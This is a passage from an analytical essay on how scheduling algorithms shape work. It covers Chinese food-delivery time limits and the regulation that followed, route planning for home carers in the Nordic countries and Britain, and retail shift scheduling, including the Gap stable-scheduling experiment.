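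Customers also came to expect faster delivery. A man in Shanghai used to watch a 45-minute television episode while he waited for his dinner. Once deliveries regularly took 26 minutes, he found a wait of just over 30 unbearable and called the rider five times. Xinmin Evening News (2025) reported a survey of 2,569 Shanghai residents in which 46.4% said they chase late orders. The platforms could fairly say that customers want speed, although faster deliveries had helped to create that demand.

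### What the accident figures show

Sun considers the shrinking limits the most important cause of the rise in riders' accidents. Renwu calls the supporting data strong, but some of it is inconsistent. In Chuang's translation, Renwu's article reports just under 10,000 traffic violations, 196 accidents and 155 casualties in Chengdu in 2018. It summarizes these figures as roughly one violation or accident a day, but 10,000 violations a year is about 27 a day.

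The Shanghai figures are clearer. Sina reported 117 accidents involving parcel couriers and food delivery riders in 2017, with 9 deaths and 134 injuries. Caixin reported 325 accidents in the first half of 2019, with 5 deaths and 324 injuries, and attributed about a third of the accidents to Ele.me and another third to Meituan. Annualized, accidents rose more than fivefold while deaths went from 9 to 10. Deaths should have risen much more if riding had become five times as dangerous, although the numbers are small enough for chance to matter. The police may have started to record more minor collisions. There were also more riders making more deliveries, and neither source gives accidents per million orders or per kilometre.

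The figures show that riders had many accidents during the years when time limits were falling. They don't measure the algorithm's effect. Measuring that would require comparing similar places with different limits.

Better evidence for a link comes from how riders respond to penalties. Police in Shanghai's Pudong district required riders to wear a numbered vest. Renwu's reporters counted riders there and found that more than 70% wore it during the day, when officers were on duty, and far fewer did after dark. Riders who respond this closely to the risk of a traffic penalty probably respond to the penalty for a late meal too. But they also hurry because they are paid by the order. One rider in Shanghai estimated that obeying every traffic law would halve the number of orders he could deliver.

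Other road users also get hurt. In February 2018 a speeding Ele.me rider in Shanghai hit a senior emergency doctor, who died a month later.

### Eight more minutes

Both companies responded on 9 September 2020, the day after the article appeared. Meituan apologised, promised riders an extra eight minutes per delivery, and said it would reduce penalties and allow more time in dangerous weather. Ele.me added a button that let customers give the rider another five or ten minutes. Critics objected that Ele.me was passing responsibility to customers.

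The effect of adding eight minutes depends on whether a platform adds them once or in every round. In the fictitious example, a single extension raises the limit from 31 minutes to 39, but the limit then falls to 36, 33 and 30 over the next three rounds, ending below where it started. If the platform instead adds eight minutes in every round, $b$ rises from 5 to 13, which exceeds the 8 spare minutes that riders want. The limits then grow until riders return to a lawful pace.

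### The "strictest algorithm"

On 26 July 2021, seven government bodies issued guidance on the rights of food delivery riders. In Sheehan and Du's translation, platforms must not use the "strictest algorithm" to assign and assess deliveries. They should instead use a "moderate algorithm" that balances several factors, and loosen the time limits. TechNode's *China vows to improve food delivery labor rights* (2021) says such guidelines are not legally binding until regulations put them into effect. Meituan still lost 60 billion dollars in market value in two days, and media reports blamed the loss largely on the guidance, according to Pekingnology's *Connecting some of the dots before Meituan sheds $60 bln in valuation*.

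Of the four estimates above, the strictest algorithm would give the rider the shortest, 30 minutes. A moderate one might use the middle value, 32.5. Meituan's published method gives 36, so on paper it allows more time than the guidance requires. But the guidance covers how to choose among the estimates, while the ratchet shortens the estimates themselves. If riders speed up until the four values are 28, 25, 30 and 24, even the longest is 30 minutes, the same limit the strictest algorithm would have set before.

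In September 2021, Meituan said it was working on two more changes. Riders would get extra time when orders surged, the weather was extreme or a restaurant was slow, and customers would see a range of arrival times instead of an exact minute. Caixin noted that it was unclear whether these changes would address unsafe routes. Meituan had introduced the range by early 2025, but Zhengzhou Evening News (2025) reported that many riders still often exceeded 25 km/h at busy times. Xing Bin, a professor who had worked as a rider for a month, told the paper that the algorithm was pushing people to run.

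### Minimum times and assumed speeds

A fixed minimum delivery time would stop the limits from shrinking, regardless of the data. Shanghai has something close to this. Under a 2023 industry code, riders must get at least 30 minutes for deliveries of up to 3 km and at least 45 minutes for those between 3 and 5 km. According to the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0958号代表建议的答复* (2026), the platforms have set the time for short deliveries at 30 minutes.

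That minimum is lower than the limits that caused the outrage. It would have permitted both Jin's 38 minutes for 3 km and the Beijing rider's 30 minutes for 2 km. It helps riders on very short trips, such as the 1 km delivery that one rider had to finish in 20 minutes. The platforms chose the lowest figure the code permits, so this is another case of a solution at the limit of its constraint.

In December 2025 the national market regulator issued a standard telling delivery platforms to calculate delivery times at an average speed of no more than 15 km/h. At that speed 3 km takes 12 minutes, about 5 minutes more than at 25 km/h. The assumed speed stays the same however fast riders actually go, so faster riding no longer shortens the time allowed for riding. The time allowed for cooking, lifts and doorways can still shrink. The standard is only a recommendation, but *New rules for food delivery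 sector* (Cheng, 2025) reports that Meituan, JD and Taobao said they would adopt it.

In May 2026, the Shanghai regulator replied to a legislator who wanted the city to set binding minimum delivery times. It said that no national or local law set specific delivery times, and that making one would take so long that industry agreements were more practical. The legislator had also complained about platforms that advertise extreme speed. The regulator answered that such an advertisement may be false if the company can't keep its promise, but is not illegal if the company has the capacity and reliably delivers on time. This protects customers when riders miss the advertised time, but it doesn't protect riders who speed to meet it.

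### Forced rest

Longer delivery time limits don't stop riders from working long days. In a 2020 survey that Caixin cites, more than 95% of riders worked over eight hours a day and 28% worked twelve.

Under *新就业形态劳动者休息和劳动报酬权益保障指引*, a guideline on rest and pay for platform workers, companies should agree maximum hours with unions or workers' representatives. When a worker reaches the maximum, the system should suggest a rest and stop sending orders for a while. If the worker is making a delivery, the pause starts after it is finished. Time spent carrying two orders at once is counted only once towards the hours.

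A forced break is a hard constraint, but its value depends on when the platform imposes it. In the Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市政协十四届二次会议第0179号提案的答复* (2024), the regulator said the city's main platforms applied a rule of 20 minutes' rest after more than four hours of continuous delivery. The rules it described in May 2026 were looser. Taobao reminds riders to rest after four hours but forces them offline for 20 minutes only after eleven hours of continuous delivery. Meituan reminds them after eight hours and then every hour, and logs them off at twelve. Either the platforms relaxed the rule or the earlier description made a reminder sound mandatory. A forced stop at twelve hours would not have affected most of the riders in the 2020 survey.

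### Algorithm filing and consultation

In April 2026 the central offices of the Communist Party and the government published a policy on platform workers. It requires companies to file their algorithms with the authorities and review them regularly. Companies must also consider the views of unions and workers' representatives when they change the rules on pay, prices or delivery times.

People's Daily Online's *New policy to strengthen rights for new occupations* calls mandatory filing a first, but in 2022 Sheehan and Du described a registry that already required Meituan and Ele.me to enter their delivery algorithms. Meituan's public entry repeated the claim about the longest of four estimates, and Ele.me's said that it would not use the minimum delivery time. The new policy seems to differ in timing and detail, since companies must now submit the basic logic, data sources and decision rules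 before they use an algorithm, according to Tang Daisheng, a professor at Beijing Jiaotong University. The data sources matter most for the shrinking time limits because they would show whether the estimates still include trips with traffic violations.

Ele.me had already signed an agreement with representatives of Shanghai's riders in April 2025, covering pricing, dispatch, time estimates and routes, and a national agreement followed in September. Li (2025), in *Ease the 'Electronic Whip' on Couriers*, reports that Taobao's formula for riders' pay now gives more weight to heavy items and to climbing stairs. A rider who had worked in Shanghai for seven years told Li that the app had stopped sending him against the traffic.

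A duty to consider riders' views is weaker than the Dutch Works Council's right to take its own plan to an arbitrator. Chinese riders also can't easily pressure a platform themselves, because police have detained riders who tried to organise independent strikes, as Sheehan and Du note.

### Stopping the clock at red lights

At a meeting in Beijing with officials from that city and Shanghai on 13 August 2026, Meituan, Taobao and JD announced that they would stop counting the time riders spend at red lights. MLex's *China food-delivery giants ease algorithmic strain on riders amid regulatory push* (2026) cites a statement from Beijing's market regulator that the companies had agreed to the measures. Meituan began the same day in the Beijing districts of Chaoyang and Tongzhou and in a development zone. The change had already started in Suzhou on 31 July, and it took effect in Wuxi and Qingdao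 on 17 August.

According to Sixth Tone's *China Tests Pausing Countdowns for Delivery Riders at Red Lights* (2026), Meituan previously built a predicted waiting time at red lights into its delivery time limits. It now combines live data from traffic lights with the rider's position, direction and route. The app displays a countdown to the green light, records the wait and extends the limit by that amount.

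The change removes one reason to run a red light. Let $L_0$ be the limit without any waiting at lights, $T_0$ the time the trip takes without it, and $w$ the wait at a red light. When the limit included a predicted wait $\bar{w}$, a rider who stopped had

$$(L_0 + \bar{w}) - (T_0 + w)$$

minutes to spare, and a rider who ran the light had $w$ minutes more. Now the rider who stops has

$$(L_0 + w) - (T_0 + w) = L_0 - T_0,$$

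which is exactly what the rider who runs the light has. If the platform also leaves the wait out of the data it uses for later limits, running lights no longer feeds the ratchet.

Riders still have two incentives to break traffic rules. Because they are paid per order, running a red light benefits them by letting them finish sooner and take another order, even when the time limit doesn't reward it. Speeding and riding against traffic can also help them meet the time limit.

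Under the August measures, which also cover traffic lights, the platforms will allow more time in bad weather, on difficult roads and when one rider takes over an order from another. Delays at restaurants will no longer lower a rider's service score. During the trip, the platforms will update the arrival time that customers see, based on an average speed of at most 15 km/h, the same speed as in the December standard. That arrival time had been earlier than the rider's deadline, so customers complained while riders were still within their limit.

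### Points instead of fines

According to the All-China Federation of Trade Unions, both platforms had fully abolished fines for late deliveries by late November 2025. A week later, Li still described Taobao's and Meituan's schemes as pilots in dozens of cities, so the change may have reached some places later. The Shanghai regulator confirmed in May 2026 that the city's main platforms had ended the deductions.

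Riders now lose points for late deliveries. Meituan's system, the Anzhun Card, works like the points on a driving licence. Riders who are repeatedly late and fall below the required score must take online or in-person training or stop receiving orders for a time. At Taobao, riders with lower scores get worse orders. City News Service's *Delivery Fines End at Meituan and Taobao, but Points Still Pressure Riders* (2025) quotes a rider who said that losing points makes it harder to avoid "long-distance and undesirable orders".

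The penalty for being late has therefore shifted from fines to more burdensome trips and training time, which still cost money for riders paid by the order. A Beijing rider told People's Daily Online in 2026 that he earned about 400 yuan in a twelve-hour day, or 33 yuan an hour. At that rate, an order that takes ten minutes longer than usual costs him about 5.50 yuan in lost time, unless the fee is higher to match. Under the old rule, a gig rider who was late with a 6.50-yuan order lost 3.25 yuan. One slow order can cost more than the old fine, and a low score may bring several such orders.

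The new penalty is also harder to see. A fine appears in the rider's pay, linked to a specific order, and the rider can dispute it. A rider who gets a long trip across the city can't easily tell whether they got it because of a low score or because nobody else was nearby.

Points do have advantages for riders. A single late order no longer costs them money directly, and they gain points for punctual deliveries. They can also recover lost points through training, according to Shanghai Administration for Market Regulation's *对市十六届人大四次会议第0607号代表建议的答复* (2026). The same document describes safety scores, which draw on traffic violations and accidents. At Meituan, the safety score is now the main score affecting dispatch, and high-scoring riders get more rewards and first choice of orders. Taobao uses traffic police data to limit how many orders high-risk riders can take and how long they can work.

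With these scores, the platforms rate safety and speed in the same system for the first time, but they still hold the rider responsible for both. Riders can keep both scores high only if the time limit is realistic. If it is too short, they either ride carefully, arrive late and lose service points, or hurry and risk losing safety points.

### Accidents, hours and pay since the changes

Li reports, without giving figures, that traffic violations and accidents among Shanghai's riders have fallen since Ele.me revised its algorithm in 2025. The city's traffic police helped to shape the revision, so they were not neutral observers of its results. They had also been enforcing traffic rules more strictly, which could explain part of any fall in accidents. By Meituan's own assessment, customers' experience and riders' protections stayed "broadly stable" during its trials of the points system.

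The evidence here on hours and pay is testimony from individual riders. The Beijing rider with the twelve-hour day said that his biggest worry was traffic safety and that "the delivery time limits are too tight". A gig rider told Renwu that before 2017 he had made about 10,000 yuan a month working nine hours a day. At 400 yuan a day, the Beijing rider would need 25 days to earn the same, working three hours longer each day. Two riders can't represent several million, and both the number of riders and the price of a delivery have changed since then.

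The red-light measure offers a better chance to find out because cities are adopting it at different times. In August 2026, Meituan was considering more than 20 other cities and expected it to cover over a million riders by the end of the year. If the police and the platforms published accidents per million orders for each city, researchers could compare cities that had adopted the measure with those that had not yet.

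## Home care: travel between visits and who pays for it

Home carers visit elderly, ill and disabled people to help them wash, dress, eat or take their medicine. Like delivery riders, they spend the day going from one address to the next. Unlike a rider's customers, though, their clients are paying for the visit rather than the journey, and some employers pay carers only for the time they spend with clients.

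In *A descriptive retrospective study of time consumption in home care services*, Holm and Angelsen (2014) analysed the schedules and driving routes of Norwegian carers. Driving took 18–26% of working time in one municipality, or 86 to 125 minutes of an eight-hour day, and 21–23% in another. The carers' route lists included the time planned for each visit but left out the driving.

### How software plans a carer's round

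In the *home care routing problem*, a planner decides which carer makes each visit, and in what order. Atta, Basto-Fernandes and Emmerich describe it as a vehicle routing problem with extra rules on time windows, skills, synchronised visits and continuity of care. A *time window* is the period in which a visit may take place. A *synchronised visit* needs two carers at once, for instance to lift someone. The required skills can be medical, but *A Decision Support System for daily scheduling and routing of home healthcare* (2024) also lists language, social skills and gender. *Continuity of care* means a client sees the same carer, or the same few, each time.

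A time window can be partly hard and partly soft. Harung (2012), in *Fordeler og ulemper ved bruk av beslutningsstøtteverktøy i hjemmesykepleien*, a Norwegian master's thesis on planning software, gives the example of a client who needs 20 minutes of help in the morning. A visit between 8:00 and 9:30 is ideal. The program may also choose a time between 7:00 and 10:30, at a penalty. If it can't fit the visit into that wider window, it leaves the visit unassigned, and the planner must call in more staff or relax a rule.

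Keeping the same carer can mean more travel, because a client's usual carer may be on the other side of town. Harung shows how a weighted sum handles this, using made-up scores for two carers, where lower is better. Carer A knows the client but has a longer drive and a heavy workload, and scores 9. Carer B is closer and has time to spare but has never met the client, and scores 12. The program would therefore choose A. But if a second client needed a visit at the same time, and A scored 10 for that visit and B scored 15, the program would send B to the first client and A to the second, because the combined score would be 22 instead of 24.

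| Plan | First client | Second client | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| A visits the first client, B the second | 9 | 15 | 24 |
| B visits the first client, A the second | 12 | 10 | 22 |

The second plan is cheaper, so the first client gets a stranger, even though the model counts continuity and A was the better choice for that client.

### A day with ten visits

In an invented example, a carer's ten half-hour visits take 5 hours. The nine journeys between them take 12 minutes each, or 1.8 hours in total, and gaps in the schedule add another 1.2 hours. The day therefore lasts 8 hours from the start of the first visit to the end of the last, not counting travel to and from home. Travel between visits takes up 22.5% of that time, which is within the Norwegian range.

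If the employer pays £13 an hour for contact time only, the carer earns £65, or about £8.13 for each hour away from home. With $c$ hours of contact, $t$ of travel, $g$ of gaps and an hourly rate of $w$, earnings per hour away are

$$\frac{wc}{c + t + g} = \frac{13 \times 5}{5 + 1.8 + 1.2} \approx 8.13.$$

The wage bill is $wc$, which doesn't depend on $t$ or $g$. As with the France Telecom technicians, a solver that minimises wages or maximises contact hours would therefore score this day the same as one with the same visits but 20-minute journeys, even though the longer journeys would take another 1.2 hours of the carer's time.

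| Hours the employer pays for | Carer's pay | Pay per hour away | Wages saved by cutting an hour of travel | Wages saved by cutting an hour of gaps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Visits only | £65.00 | £8.13 | £0 | £0 |
| Visits and travel | £88.40 | £11.05 | £13 | £0 |
| The whole day | £104.00 | £13.00 | £13 | £13 |

An employer that pays for travel has a reason to shorten it. But if waiting time between visits is still unpaid, the scheduling software may leave a carer waiting in the car for half an hour to save five minutes of driving.

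### What British law requires

The £65 day would be unlawful in Britain for an employee on the adult minimum wage. Under the National Minimum Wage Regulations 2015, travel between assignments counts as working time, but travel between home and an assignment does not. Waiting to start the next assignment also counts, unless the worker is on a rest break.

From April 2026 the minimum wage for workers aged 21 and over is £12.71 an hour. The carer's visits and journeys take 6.8 hours, so the employer must pay at least £86.43 for the day. The gaps average only 8 minutes each, but if they count too, the minimum for the day is £101.68.

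The law doesn't require a separate payment for travel. Compliance depends on total pay and total working time over a pay period, so an employer can pay for visits alone if the rate is high enough. Here that rate is about £17.29 per contact hour, or £20.34 if the gaps count as working time. But a rate that is lawful for one round may be unlawful for another. At £17.29, a carer with 20-minute journeys would earn £86.45 for 8 hours of visits and travel, or £10.81 an hour. The employer can check whether a rate is lawful only by recording travel time, even if the scheduling objective ignores it.

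Carers have won cases on this point. In *Whittlestone v BJP Home Support* (2013), the Employment Appeal Tribunal held that a carer's travel between clients was working time. In 2020 an employment tribunal counted travel and waits of up to 60 minutes between visits as working time for carers on Haringey Council contracts in London. The Haringey ruling doesn't bind other tribunals, but the gaps in the invented day are far shorter than 60 minutes.

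More than half of the home carers who answered *Time to Care*, a 2012 survey by the union UNISON, said they were not paid for travel between visits. About four in five said their schedules made them rush or leave a client early. The survey is old, and carers with complaints may have been more likely to answer. Burns (2023) still describes British home care jobs as insecure and badly paid in *Is it time for job quality*, and cites studies linking high staff turnover to these conditions and to heavier workloads.

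### Laps Care and its reported savings

In the Nordic countries, where municipalities run or fund most home care, planning software has spread widely. The best-known system is Laps Care, developed in Sweden in 2002. Its developers, Eveborn, Flisberg and Rönnqvist, describe the method in *LAPS CARE* (2006). The program builds each day's plan from possible rounds and improves it by repeatedly matching carers with visits. Harung lists four goals for the system: the fastest routes, the fewest carers per client, a fair division of work, and respect for personal wishes. Every plan must also meet the requirements for skills and time windows.

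*Operations Research Improves Quality and Efficiency in Home Care*, a later paper on the system, reports a 10–15% gain in efficiency, worth 20–30 million euros a year across 4,000 carers, or 5,000 to 7,500 euros per carer. The forecast for Stockholm was also 20–30 million euros, but for 15,000 carers, or about 1,300 to 2,000 euros each. Either the developers were being cautious about Stockholm or they expected smaller gains there.

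Little of this can be attributed to shorter journeys. The developers report better routes, but *O.R. Improves Quality and Efficiency in Home Health Care*, a summary by INFORMS, the professional society for operations research, emphasises that planning time fell by two thirds and that employers needed fewer extra staff. It also reports considerable improvements in continuity and the fairness of workloads. The clearest figure for travel comes from another system, a model by Trautsamwieser and Hirsch (2011). In a test on Austrian Red Cross routes, cited by Harung, the model could have cut driving time by 45% compared with manual planning.

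Minimising travel is not in itself a spillover cost, because a shorter route is good for the carer as well as the employer, and can even help carers whose employer doesn't pay for their journeys. But the developers judged a plan's efficiency by its travel time and by whether every visit had a carer, and its quality by continuity for the client. A schedule could do well on all three measures and leave the carer no time for a break. Groop, Ketokivi and colleagues (2017), in *Improving home care*, object that researchers take such objectives as given, although the people involved only partly agree on them.

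### Who gets the saved time

If better routing cut each journey in the invented example from 12 minutes to 8, it would save 36 minutes over the day. The employer could then let the carer finish early or add an eleventh visit, which would take 30 minutes plus another 8-minute journey.

| Use of the saved time | Hours away | Pay if only visits are paid | Pay if the whole day is paid |
|---|---|---|---|
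| Original day | 8.0 | £65.00 | £104.00 |
| Carer finishes early | 7.4 | £65.00 | £96.20 |
| Carer makes an extra visit | 8.03 | £71.50 | £104.43 |

A carer who is paid only for visits benefits either way, because finishing early loses them no pay and an extra visit earns them £6.50. A carer who is paid for the whole day loses £7.80 by finishing 36 minutes early, and an extra visit means more work for almost the same pay. If daily pay were guaranteed, the carer could finish early without losing money, but the employer could also add an eleventh visit without paying extra. The manager could instead use the 36 minutes to make each existing visit 3.6 minutes longer, or give the carer a break.

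Harung interviewed 12 employees in five Norwegian municipalities and one Swedish one about what had happened in practice. Some carers said that shorter morning meetings and, in some places, better routes now gave them more time for clients, but this time went into more visits rather than longer ones. Bengtsfors, the Swedish municipality, was able to move the equivalent of 2.5 full-time posts to other work. In Ringerike, managers used to call in a stand-in almost automatically when someone was ill. With the software, they first spread the missing person's visits among the other staff and then decide whether they need a stand-in.

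The interviewees still liked the software, and Harung reports that none of them wanted to go back. Carers had a clearer picture of their day and forgot fewer tasks. They could also show a manager that a schedule was too full, which had been hard to prove before. Work was divided more evenly, so carers who had previously had an easy day or picked the easier visits got more of it. But carers had less say in planning their day, and some workplaces forbade them to swap visits. Harung found some of his interviewees through the software companies, and his supervisor was Rönnqvist, so the sample may lean towards satisfied users. He also covered several systems, some of which don't optimise routes.

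Managers were responsible for much of this. Only Bengtsfors had adjusted its optimisation goals. The others used their existing settings, and when there were more visits than the staff could handle, planners assigned the remainder by hand.

Workloads in Sweden were also rising before the software spread. According to *How does the distribution of work tasks among home care personnel relate*, a carer met an average of 4.0 clients a day in the 1980s, 8.6 in 2005 and 11.8 in 2015. More than half of the increase had happened by 2005, when Laps Care was three years old. Carers were also doing less cleaning and more personal care, which may suit shorter visits. The software made it easier to fit more visits into a day, but it did not create the demand for them.

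### Minute-by-minute schedules and stress

*Styrning av hemtjänsten* (Brooks, 2025), a report for Sweden's National Board of Health and Welfare, surveyed managers in 88 municipalities and city districts. Half of the municipalities set times for individual activities, mostly from standard values. In 24%, carers must follow these times as exactly as possible, and in 15% they can't use the time for anything else the client needs that day. When a task overruns, the carer has to make up the time elsewhere.

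Research that Brooks reviews links this kind of control to time pressure and worse working conditions. However, if a municipality pays a care company for the hours it has approved, the company has no direct financial reason to deliver all of them. Paying only for hours delivered protects the client from visits that end early, but it requires detailed time records. Managers at private companies told the board that the amount paid mattered more than the payment method, because a low rate left no slack under either method.

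In Finland, care policy aims for practical nurses to spend about 60% of their working day in direct contact with clients. The invented day reaches 62.5%, but only because it has no breaks or paperwork. A manager can raise the percentage by shortening journeys or cutting breaks, and the measure doesn't distinguish between the two. *Care continuity, team autonomy and resource planning systems* (Ruotsalainen, Väisänen and colleagues, 2025) found that care took up 50% of nurses' day on average, even counting indirect work such as care planning, so these nurses were below the target. Breaks took up 5%, or 24 minutes in eight hours.

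The study used data collected in October 2021 from 384 nurses in 17 Finnish home care units. Nurses who saw more different clients, or had less break time, reported more time pressure. Time pressure was also higher where the planning software kept to care teams only "to some extent" (2.43 on a scale from 1 to 5) than where it did so fully (1.99). Keeping to care teams means sending nurses to their own clients even when this makes the routes longer. A longer drive to a familiar client may therefore be less tiring than a short one to a stranger, whose notes the nurse has to read and whose home she doesn't know.

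The comparison doesn't prove that the software caused the difference, because the researchers measured everything at one time and couldn't adjust this comparison for other differences between units. Teams with more autonomy also reported less pressure, and good managers might provide both autonomy and better software. Interviews make the connection more plausible. In *Job demand and job resource factors explaining stress and job satisfaction*, Finnish home care nurses said that planners systematically allowed too little time for visits, and one said they hadn't had time for an afternoon coffee break in many years.

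Some places have loosened their schedules. Innovation in Politics' *More Influence for the Elderly, as Stockholm Reforms Domestic Care Services* reports that Stockholm replaced "Minute Control" with "Frame Time" to allocate time more flexibly. It is unclear whether such reforms reduce stress, because a review cited by Brooks found that a lot of freedom can harm carers' mental health when they are already overloaded. Stockholm School of Economics' *Research on the effect of moving away from minute-by-minute schedules* describes field experiments, running until 2027, that could help answer this question. Researchers are randomly assigning home care units to flexible scheduling or their usual methods, then tracking well-being and the quality of care.

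### Models that balance workload and continuity

Newer models count some of what the travel objective leaves out. *Mathematical models and heuristics for the home health care routing and scheduling* (2023) minimises carers' waiting time and the differences in their workloads. It assumes that carers receive their regular pay however much care they give, so the employer pays for the gaps. If carer $k$ works $W_k$ hours and the average is $\bar{W}$, the measure of imbalance is

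$$\sum_k |W_k - \bar{W}|.$$

Many studies use the difference between the longest and shortest working times instead, which ignores everyone in between. Four carers who work 6, 7, 7 and 8 hours have the same 2-hour range as four who work 6, 6, 8 and 8. The sum of differences is 2 for the first group and 4 for the second. But the sum would be 0 if all four worked 10 hours, so the model also forbids overtime.

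*Robust Routing and Scheduling of Home Healthcare Workers* (2024) requires that nobody work overtime, even if journeys and visits take as long as the model's worst case allows, and that each patient have exactly one carer throughout a period of care. The overtime rule protects carers from optimistic travel estimates. However, the agency accepts a patient only if it can meet both conditions, so part of the burden may fall on people it turns away.

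Continuity can also improve without a stricter model. Groop and colleagues worked with the Finnish city of Espoo to address uneven demand as well as routes. Aalto University's *Improved home care services and reduced workload for carers* describes the resulting approach, in which some carers form a shared pool and go where they are needed most. Groop reports that municipalities that adopted it used 30–60% fewer short-term stand-ins. Clients then see fewer strangers, but carers in the pool probably travel more and know fewer of their clients.

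Carers with equal hours can still have unequal work, since lifting a heavy client is harder than heating a meal. In Denmark, *Reorganization of work schedules for better distribution of work* tested schedules that shared out the physical and emotional demands among 27 carers over seven weeks. Staff classified the work in a workshop, and each carer talked to the schedule coordinator before the schedules changed. Average physical fatigue fell from 63 to 48 on a 100-point scale, and emotional fatigue fell from 67 to 53. Scores for workload and pace did not clearly change. Only 19 carers answered at the start and 16 during the trial, and the extra attention may have made them feel better, so a larger trial is needed to confirm the effect.

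## Shops and restaurants: labour matched to demand by the hour

Most shop and restaurant staff work in one place, so unlike home carers they travel only to work and back. That trip takes as long for a three-hour shift as for an eight-hour one. But customers come in rushes, and an employer that wants to pay staff only for the rushes needs many short shifts.

### From a sales forecast to a shift

*Stable Scheduling Increases Productivity and Sales* (Williams, Lambert and colleagues, 2018) describes how large retailers make a weekly schedule. The finance department takes the store's sales or customer numbers from the same week a year earlier and adjusts them for weather and business trends. A formula then converts expected sales into hours of labour. The software assigns those hours first to full-time staff and then to part-timers, at times when they have said they can work. Part-timers usually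 offer more hours than the store needs, so each gets only a few.

Employers can match staff to demand over periods such as 15, 30 or 60 minutes, according to Workday's *Reference*, an October 2026 guide to the company's scheduling software. The employer chooses the period, the shortest and longest permitted shift, and whether a schedule may exceed the labour budget. The guide recommends turning on a setting that favours the same shifts from week to week, because this makes schedules faster to calculate. For the same reason, it suggests leaving meal breaks out of the schedule where no rule requires them.

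In a fictitious example, a café needs two extra people from 11:00 to 14:00 and again from 16:00 to 19:00. It pays $15 an hour, and each worker's round trip to work takes 90 minutes.

| Schedule | Paid hours | Wages | Total travel | Travel per paid hour | Pay per hour away from home |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four 3-hour shifts | 12 | $180 | 6 hours | 30 minutes | $10.00 |
| Two 8-hour shifts | 16 | $240 | 3 hours | about 11 minutes | $12.63 |

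The short shifts save the café $60 a day but add 3 hours to the workers' combined travel time. A solver that minimises wages would choose them even if every worker lived two hours away. It also doesn't account for the work staff could do in the two quiet hours of the long shifts, such as cleaning, restocking or training a new colleague. If the employer set a minimum shift of four hours, four short shifts would cost $240, the same as the long shifts, and the solver could return either schedule.

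Lean Blog's *Is Wal-Mart’s Algorithmic Scheduling Lean — or Disrespectful to People?* (2007) quotes an early press report warning that, under such systems, someone who used to work three eight-hour days might now work six four-hour days. Both schedules have 24 paid hours, but a worker with a 90-minute round trip would spend 9 hours a week commuting instead of 4.5. The software also alerted managers when a worker was close to full-time status or overtime, so they could cut that person's hours and avoid paying higher wages and benefits.

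### Late changes, on-call shifts and clopenings

A forecast of Saturday's demand is usually more accurate on Friday than two weeks earlier. If changing a shift costs the employer nothing, the cheapest policy is to publish the schedule late and keep revising it.

On-call shifts follow the same logic. Say the café has a 30% chance of needing another person for four hours on Saturday. A firm shift costs $60. With somebody on call, the café pays the $60 only if it's busy, which comes to $18 on average. The worker has to keep all four hours free either way, and can't take other work in that time.

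A *clopening* is a closing shift and the next opening shift worked by the same person. Someone who locks up at 23:00 and opens at 7:00 has eight hours between shifts. If the trip home and back takes an hour and a half, six and a half hours remain for eating, washing and sleeping. When staff earn the same hourly wage, the two shifts cost the same whoever works them, so a solver that minimises wages can assign both to one person unless it is given a rule on rest.

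These practices are common in the United States. *How Well is Fair Workweek Working?* (Schneider and Harknett, 2026) reports surveys of workers in shops, food service, logistics and hospitality between 2023 and 2025. Of these, 59% regularly got less than two weeks' notice of their schedule, 63% had the timing of a shift changed, 42% worked clopenings, 26% worked on call in the month before they were surveyed, and 15% lost a whole shift to a cancellation.

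### Software, store managers and head office

Williams and colleagues ran their experiment at Gap, the American clothing chain. Head office set each store's weekly labour budget from a sales forecast, the software filled those hours with shifts, and the store manager could edit the schedule. One manager described emails sent to the whole district with the stores that had gone over budget highlighted in red.

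Some of the trouble came from the software, which treated staff as interchangeable, so a shift could lack people with the right skills. It also made it difficult to copy a good schedule from one week to the next. Many managers therefore changed its schedules by hand, and at another retailer managers edited 70% of them. Gap's managers said head office discouraged this. Some people there attributed the complaints to "emotional scheduling", an idea that software vendors promoted.

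Changes in customer numbers explain less of the instability in schedules than retailers tend to assume. At Gap, they accounted for only 30% of the variation in weekly payroll hours. Managers blamed head office for much of the rest. One store expected 250 boxes of stock and received 11. Another had four days' notice of a visit by company leaders, and its manager added 100 to 150 hours of work to prepare. Promotions also changed after managers published their schedules. Staff who called in sick caused late changes too. But the evidence about the other 70% comes mostly from interviews, and store managers may notice head office's mistakes more readily than their own.

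Some managers took on the burden themselves. One came in at 2 a.m. to handle a delivery rather than ask staff to do it.

The labour budget can also ratchet down. If a store cuts staff hours and loses 2% of its sales because customers can't find anyone to help them, the next year's forecast starts 2% lower, and so does the budget. Williams and colleagues argue that this keeps sales and productivity lower than they could be. Software does the calculation, but managers make the first cut, often to meet a quarterly profit target.

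### The experiment at Gap

In October 2015 Gap stopped using on-call shifts and told all its American stores to publish schedules two weeks ahead. The experiment tested the effects of further changes in 28 stores around San Francisco and Chicago from November 2015 to August 2016. The researchers randomly assigned 25 of the stores and kept the other three in the treatment group because they had helped to develop the measures, for a total of 19 treatment stores and 9 control stores.

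Managers in the treatment stores tried to use the same start and end times throughout the week, and to give each person the same shifts from week to week. They offered a core group of part-timers a "soft guarantee" of at least 20 hours a week. Staff could swap shifts through an app without asking a manager. Gap also paid for extra staff hours in thirteen of the stores, at times when the researchers expected the added staff to raise sales.

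The software kept producing schedules as before. Managers usually had to override part or all of them to carry out the changes, so any improvement came from the managers' corrections.

| Measure | With the changes | Without them |
|---|---|---|
| Shifts at the same time of day, out of 16 a month | nearly 10 | about 9 |
| Shifts that started or ended at least 15 minutes off schedule | 41% | 46% |
| Average scheduled hours per week | 16.6 | 17.7 |
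| Staff who said they had input into which days they worked | 75% | 66% |

Schedules became only a little more stable, and staff were no more likely to be scheduled for the same days each week. Part-timers with the soft guarantee went from 21 hours a week to 26, but managers offered it to only 77 people. The average worker got fewer hours, although about half of all part-timers wanted more.

The effect on the business was larger. Median sales rose by 7%, and the treatment stores took in $4,363 a week more on average than the control stores. Over 19 stores and 35 weeks, that is about $2.9 million in revenue, not profit. Sales per hour of labour rose by 5%. The only direct expense was about $31,200 for extra staff hours, but the researchers did not count the time managers spent on the changes.

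A later analysis in the journal Management Science found a smaller rise in sales. According to Equitable Growth's *New research explains how better-quality work schedules increase U.S. retail workers’ productivity*, productivity rose by 5.1%, from a 3.3% increase in sales and a 1.8% saving in labour. In the article's account, the saving came from greater effort and less lateness. But a saving in labour can also mean less pay for staff who wanted more work.

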